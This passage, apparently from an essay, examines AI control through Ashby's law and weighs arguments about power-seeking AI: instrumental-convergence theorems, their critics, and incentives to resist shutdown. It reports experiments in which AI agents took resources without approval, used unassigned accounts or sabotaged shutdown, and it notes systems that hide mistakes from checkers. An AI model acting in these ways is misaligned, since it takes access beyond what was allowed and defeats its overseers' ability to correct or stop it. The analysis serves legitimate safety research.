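The list of outcomes that matter may also get longer. A system that chooses music for a shop can do little harm, but one that also manages the food supply affects many more things that people care about. The reply also depends heavily on the kind of system. If a system hides its mistakes or learns which decisions people check, it resembles the fencing opponent who looks for the missing parry, and averages and random samples are no longer reliable. The argument that people must match a system's growth is fairly weak when the system is honest and refers the right questions to them.

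### Keeping people able to respond

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* considers how AI changes both sides of Ashby's inequality. AI can increase people's variety, for instance by letting someone with no training write a program. It can also add to the disturbances they face, such as forged evidence or floods of poor scientific papers.

AI can also reduce people's own abilities. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers removed it without warning. They then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. The loss matters most if the assistant might fail when someone needs it. For example, people who use matches and can no longer light a fire by rubbing sticks together are usually better off, as long as they can still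 buy matches.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* therefore recommends that people gain new skills that, together with AI, leave them more capable overall, even if they don't preserve every skill they have now. It reports research on management consultants who worked with AI. Those who questioned and extended its answers learned new skills in using AI, and those who gave it selected tasks became better at their own work. Those who handed over most of their thinking gained neither benefit.

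For organisations, the paper recommends giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and taking some of it back when performance gets worse. The payments company Klarna shows why average performance can mislead. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine questions in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Service quality later fell, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. An organisation that has kept some experienced staff can reverse this kind of decision much more easily.

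Strict rules make an AI system or an employee more predictable to a supervisor, but they also remove responses that might be needed in an emergency. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recommends continuously monitoring this balance between control and the ability to cope, because a rule that suits current conditions may not suit future ones.

At the scale of humanity, the paper focuses more on variety between systems than on the size of any one of them. It cites an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for businesses that build on large language models. Suppose three systems each fail on one day in a hundred. All three will fail together on about one day in a million if the failures are independent, but could do so on one day in a hundred if they share the same flaw. A fourth system with that flaw would add computing capacity without reducing this risk.

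The paper suggests obligations that increase with a company's importance, modelled on the rules that require the largest banks to hold more capital. It also favours more competition between AI suppliers. Competition may help with failures specific to one company, but competitors that train similar models on similar data can still make the same mistakes.

It also recommends more broadly that failures be made recoverable, since preventing all of them is impossible. If each failure causes half of another one on average, a single failure leads to an average of two in total, including itself. If each causes nine-tenths of another, the total is ten, and if each causes one or more, the failures can keep spreading. Backup systems, trained staff and the ability to switch something off can all reduce the average number of further failures each one causes, without anyone having to foresee every disturbance.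 These measures are much less useful against a failure that leaves nobody able to respond, so people still need enough capacity in advance for failures of that kind.

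## From needing capacity to acquiring resources

People who supervise a powerful AI system may need capacity in place before anything goes wrong, and so may the system itself. One argument starts from this need and concludes that reliable systems will gather power. On this view, a system that must succeed under all possible conditions needs enough capacity to handle them all, and no fixed amount is enough if the range of conditions is open-ended. A system that reliably steers outcomes will therefore, according to the argument, keep acquiring more capacity, including energy, money, computers and influence over people.

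The argument applies even to a system that doesn't want power for its own sake. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith examines the hypothesis that strategic, intelligent agents will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because it helps them pursue whatever objectives they have. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of an AI that consumes the Earth to build computers that search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

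Benson-Tilsen and Soares also answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superior intelligence will do. Someone playing a much stronger chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. They argue that we can similarly expect a very capable system to gather resources even if we can't foresee how.

Ashby's law supports only the beginning of this argument, the claim that success requires enough responses. The rest needs other premises.

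### The missing premises

Suppose an AI system manages the heating of a house, and the heater is too weak only on the coldest nights. At least five things must be true for the system to respond by acquiring outside resources.

| Premise | How it can fail in the house |
|---|---|
| Present capacity falls short | Nights cold enough to defeat the heater never come |
| Outside resources are the cheapest remedy | Insulation costs less than more heating power |
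| The system can find and take the remedy | The system can only turn the heater up and down |
| Neither cost nor any limit stops it | An occasional cold night is cheaper than the remedy, or the owner has capped spending |
| Nobody else has supplied the capacity | The owner fits a stronger heater before winter |

The last premise is easy to overlook because the system appears in the argument as if it were on its own. Most equipment gets more capacity when an owner or designer decides to add it. The tortoise got its capacity through natural selection. Heaters may become ten times as powerful over several generations of design without any heater acquiring anything.

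These premises are much more plausible for some systems than for others. An AI agent with a bank account and internet access might order a generator, which a thermostat can't do. The argument is strongest for a system that has an open-ended task, can obtain many resources and doesn't expect others to supply what it needs.

### When acquisition is worth its cost

A system that could acquire resources may still have better options. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a cold spell that the heater can't handle. The system can remove this risk by acquiring a generator and a second heater at a cost of 12, or by insulating the house at a cost of 8. Insulating is the better of the two, and whether it is worth doing depends on how bad the cold spell would be.

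| Loss if the cold spell comes | Expected loss | Best choice | Best choice without insulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | Tolerate the risk | Tolerate the risk |
| 500 | 10 | Insulate | Tolerate the risk |
| 1,000 | 20 | Insulate | Acquire |

Insulation becomes worthwhile when the loss exceeds 400. If acquisition is the only remedy, it becomes worthwhile when the loss exceeds 600. The weather and the heater are the same in every row, so the law of requisite variety can't explain why the choices differ.

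This calculation includes only the costs the system takes into account. Suppose the system could take the generator from a neighbour, who would bear 7 of its cost of 12. If the system ignores the neighbour's loss, it counts a cost of only 5. Acquisition then beats insulation and becomes worthwhile at a loss of just 250. The system is now more acquisitive, although the reliability required of it has not increased.

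A system that minimizes expected cost will also stop acquiring capacity at some point, even if disturbances have no upper limit. Suppose the chance of a disturbance larger than x is 1/x², and each unit of capacity costs 1. If a failure would cost 1,000, the total expected cost with x units of capacity is x + 1,000/x², which is lowest at about 12.6 units. If a failure would cost a million, the best amount is about 126 units, which is ten times as much capacity for a failure that costs a thousand times as much.

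But if the system's objective rewards reliability and puts no penalty on capacity, and disturbances have no upper limit, then each extra unit of capacity makes failure slightly less likely and the system always has a reason to add more. The same is true if the objective penalises capacity but ranks any gain in reliability, however small, above that penalty. An instruction to minimise the chance of failure, with no limit on resources, has this form.

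### Three kinds of power

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) examine the step from robustness to resources and argue that "power" has at least three meanings in discussions of AI.

Resource-control power is the ability to allocate, withhold or otherwise control resources that matter to humanity, including other people's actions. The president of the United States has a great deal of it. Controlling one of Jupiter's moons wouldn't count, even if the moon were very useful for some goal, because humanity's fate doesn't depend on it.

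Goal-robust power means being well placed to reach a fixed goal in varying circumstances. Goal-agnostic power means being well placed to reach a wide variety of goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has. A heating system that can hold a house at 20°C in any weather, but at no other temperature, has a lot of goal-robust power if its goal is 20°C, but very little goal-agnostic power. Ashby's law is about something close to goal-robust power, since the target stays the same while the disturbances vary.

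Levinstein and Rushing give the example of two people travelling to an airport by bus. One has enough money for a taxi if the bus breaks down, so she has more power to get there than the other. The money matters because it lets her change her plan, and she doesn't need to own the taxi. A traveller can also keep her options open by trying the train first, because she can still take a taxi afterwards, whereas taking the taxi first would rule out the train.

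Levinstein and Rushing expect a capable AI with a distant goal to seek goal-robust power. Whether it will also seek resource-control power depends on its goal and on what it can already do. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems needs money for food and shelter, but spending years getting rich would leave less time for mathematics. They suggest that most people would accept an easy ten million dollars, but many would avoid becoming president, even though a president controls far more.

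Levinstein and Rushing's more exotic example is an AI that calculates the digits of π. It might do better to seed the galaxy with hardy engineered microbes that calculate π than to turn all the matter it can reach into computers, because the microbes could survive hostile AIs, alien civilisations and cosmic disasters. They also suggest that, instead of seizing chip factories, the AI might try to preserve an economy that can make chips, improve their design and withstand environmental damage.

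These plans show that the most robust way to reach a goal need not be the one that controls the most material. They still aren't very reassuring, because microbes spreading through the galaxy might leave little room for anyone else, and an AI that depends on the economy might decide that it needs to run the economy itself.

The paper gives two reasons to doubt that an AI will seek power over resources. It will do so only if that power is part of a robust plan for its particular goal, and when it works backwards from the goal, the conditions it finds necessary for success may have little to do with the resources people usually fight over. But the AI might see people, or another AI they could build, as a threat to its survival. It might also need large amounts of a material that people need, or harm people as a side effect, as people harm animals when they develop land.

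Levinstein and Rushing therefore remain agnostic about resource-control power until somebody specifies the goal and how the AI could robustly achieve it. They consider both very high and very low confidence unreasonable. They personally estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. This estimate is a judgement that doesn't follow from their distinctions, but a risk that large would be ample reason for precautions.

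### Whether shutdown is a disturbance

Levinstein and Rushing do predict that an advanced AI will probably want itself or a successor with the same goal to survive, at least until it has fully achieved that goal. The qualification matters because whether shutdown counts as a disturbance depends on what the system has to keep steady and for how long.

If the heating system's task is to keep the house at 20°C forever, switching it off threatens the outcome just as a cold night does, but if its task is to do so only until the owner switches it off, shutdown completes the task. The two systems can have the same heater, sensors and record of success, so robustness alone doesn't determine whether a system has a reason to resist being switched off.

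The scoring has to match the intended task. If the system earns a point for every warm hour, it loses all later points when it is shut down, even if nobody described shutdown as a failure. If it is scored on the fraction of its running time that the house is warm, it can avoid lowering its score by switching itself off before a blizzard. A designer who wants the system to be indifferent to shutdown has to avoid both scoring methods.

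### Theorems that count options

Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the rewards an agent gets for being in each state.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a hall that leads to three rooms. It stays in whichever room it chooses. There are four possible end states, counting shutdown, and 24 ways of assigning four different rewards to them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, so a patient agent that maximises its reward enters the hall in the other 18.

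The theorem covers much more complicated environments. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, once the states are relabelled, and that no other action leads to either set. Then, for any distribution of the agent's rewards, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

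Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If every reward is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, being shut down has a power of 0.5 and being in the hall has a power of 0.75. Adding rooms would raise the hall's power by less and less, to 0.9 with nine rooms and 0.99 with 99.

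This counts reachable outcomes, much as Ashby's theorem counts responses, and neither measures energy or money. It is closest to goal-agnostic power because the goal is what varies. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares build resources into their model from the start. An agent divides its resources among several regions of a universe, and each region's share determines what the agent can do there. The agent aims for the regions to end up in the states it values most overall. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses, plus extra, as building solar panels eventually does.

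Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could with nothing from that region. Then every optimal plan takes new resources from the region. This also holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region. If the region's best and worst states differ in value by 5, a gain of 8 is enough.

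They illustrate this with regions made of 0s and 1s. The agent wants as many 1s as possible and can destroy one bit to get the energy to flip another. It will usually destroy nearly everything in a region it doesn't care about, and even where it values the 1s, it still flips or destroys almost every 0. People who lived in either kind of region and cared about something other than 1s would do badly.

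Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who thinks such an agent would leave humanity alone must show that the agent would lose more than it gained by taking our resources. They add that pointing to the far greater energy in space isn't enough, because the agent could take both. They consider such a net loss implausible on Earth, where each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

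Their conclusion depends on extra resources improving the result. On a day at −10°C, the heated house needs about 520 million joules, which is the sunlight falling on roughly 52 square metres of land. Once the house is at 20°C, more sunlight can't bring it any closer to 20°C. But if the goal is to minimise the chance of ever missing 20°C, more stored energy may always help a little. The model contains no chance events, so it doesn't show how much a system must acquire to be robust.

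### Objections to the theorems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these results fall well short of what people use them to show. He points out that an argument for catastrophe works only if agents pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity.

He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. In the model with regions, a sensible designer would have the agent give the human region a large weight, and the agent might then move resources into that region from elsewhere. This is a fair point about the mathematics, but the example with 0s and 1s suggests a partial reply, which is that a large weight doesn't help people much if it is attached to the wrong thing.

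Thorstad's best objection to counting states is what he calls the Dreamland Problem. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. With ten dream states in place of shutdown, the example with three rooms would have 13 end states, ten of them dreams, so most assignments of rewards would favour Dreamland.

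If this trick works, the danger is easy to fix. If it fails because a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict that agent's behavior. Either result is a problem for predicting shutdown resistance from the number of states alone. The count is more informative when the agent's goal is likely to distinguish between the states.

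In the more recent *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad extends his criticism to informal arguments for the thesis, including one from misaligned goals, and concludes that no leading defence supports a strong enough version of it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money. An AI that only wants to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to gather resources first.

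In his model, the agent is no more likely to prefer one plan to another than the reverse. He finds some bias towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

More choices can even mean more danger. Suppose the agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. With at most nine rounds, it has ten possible plans, because it can stop before any of the nine rounds or play them all. Nine of these plans begin with playing, so if all ten are equally likely, there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent will play the first round.

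Readers of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, raised an objection that seems to me stronger than his replies allow.

 

One reader agreed that any two complete plans may be equally likely to be preferred, but pointed out that most of the best plans could still begin with "improve technology".

A clock face with 60 minute marks shows how this can happen. Suppose the hand starts at 12, and an agent has three moves to bring it as close as possible to a randomly chosen mark. Each move shifts the hand one minute in either direction or leaves it still. The agent can instead use its first move to get a tool that makes each later shift ten minutes. For any two marks where the hand could end up, as many targets are closer to one as to the other. Yet the tool gives a better result for 47 of the 60 targets, and going without it is better for only 12.

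The example assumes that the agent values neighbouring marks similarly. Gallow assumes instead that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help us predict the value of any other. The agent's favourite among the 11 marks it can reach is then equally likely to be any of them. Six are reachable only without the tool and four only with it, so the tool loses its advantage. Another reader of Gallow's draft objected that we should expect similar worlds to have similar value. That seems right for most practical goals, such as keeping a house warm, and it makes useful tools and resources more attractive than they are in Gallow's model.

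In reply to an earlier version of the objection, Gallow said that there may be more plans that start by gaining power, but that their results may also be less predictable. He didn't know which effect would be stronger. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but notes that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

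### What AI agents do when resources run short

Experiments can test whether AI agents take resources they aren't supposed to. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten AI models seven office-style computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which was usually against the rules.

In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service from slowing down as its budget ran out. It could adjust the services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it could submit a computing job through its own account or through a higher-quota account it hadn't been assigned. Other tasks tested whether it would interfere with shutdown controls to keep a training run or a virtual machine going.

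The researchers ran each task in eight versions, varying factors such as whether anyone was monitoring the agent, how clear the rules were and whether the official procedure worked. Running each version three times gave 1,680 runs in total. They scored what the agent did to the files and services rather than its stated reasoning, which might not be reliable.

Agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models took about 57 of these shortcuts, in 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9 per cent of the shortcuts. The total includes versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it doesn't measure only disobedience.

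Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. This resembles the house without insulation, where acquisition becomes attractive because the cheaper remedy is gone. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect, although higher stakes make acquisition more worthwhile in the calculation for the house. The agents may not have weighed the stakes that way, or the wording may have barely changed how much success mattered to them.

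These results are evidence that some agents will break rules to get what a task requires. They don't show agents acquiring more than the task requires, because a shortcut typically provided just what the agent needed to finish. The tasks were also short, so agents had little opportunity to accumulate resources over time.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that a study by Hopman and colleagues also found little scheming in realistic settings, but that adding prompts that encouraged agency could change the results considerably. They also describe experiments in which models often sabotaged shutdown during simple maths tasks. Follow-up work suggested that ambiguous instructions explained much of this behaviour. If an agent is told to finish its work and isn't sure that shutdown takes priority, it may treat shutdown as an obstacle.

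Other tests show that AI models can acquire resources and deploy computing power when somebody prompts them or gives them suitable tools. The premise that a system can find and take the remedy is therefore becoming harder to dismiss, but these tests don't establish how often a system will do so when it has an approved alternative.

### Internal growth also uses resources

A defender of the original argument might reply that the contrast between internal and external capacity is misleading, because a better model of the world needs memory, processors and electricity. If robust systems must keep improving their models, they must keep using more resources, even if their external capacity, such as the size of a heater, stays the same.

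The reply is correct that models have physical requirements, but these can be small, and they needn't grow while the task and the system being modelled stay the same.

Some tasks demand far more computing power than heating a house does. A computer that checks a billion possibilities a second can search every string of 12 decimal digits in 1,000 seconds. Searching every string of 18 digits would take the same computer about 32 years, or a million such computers 1,000 seconds. Minsky's example is more like this search, because a system looking for a proof may always be able to use more computing power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise suggest that their model leaves out some reasons that agents with limited reasoning ability may have to acquire computers.

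Even then, the system has alternatives to acquiring hardware. A better search method may rule out most of the possibilities, or it may be able to rent computers for a week without controlling the company that owns them. But if it values finishing sooner, has no set budget and can't improve its method, each extra computer is worth having. Limits on its spending and access then matter much more than for a heating controller, which might never use a second processor.
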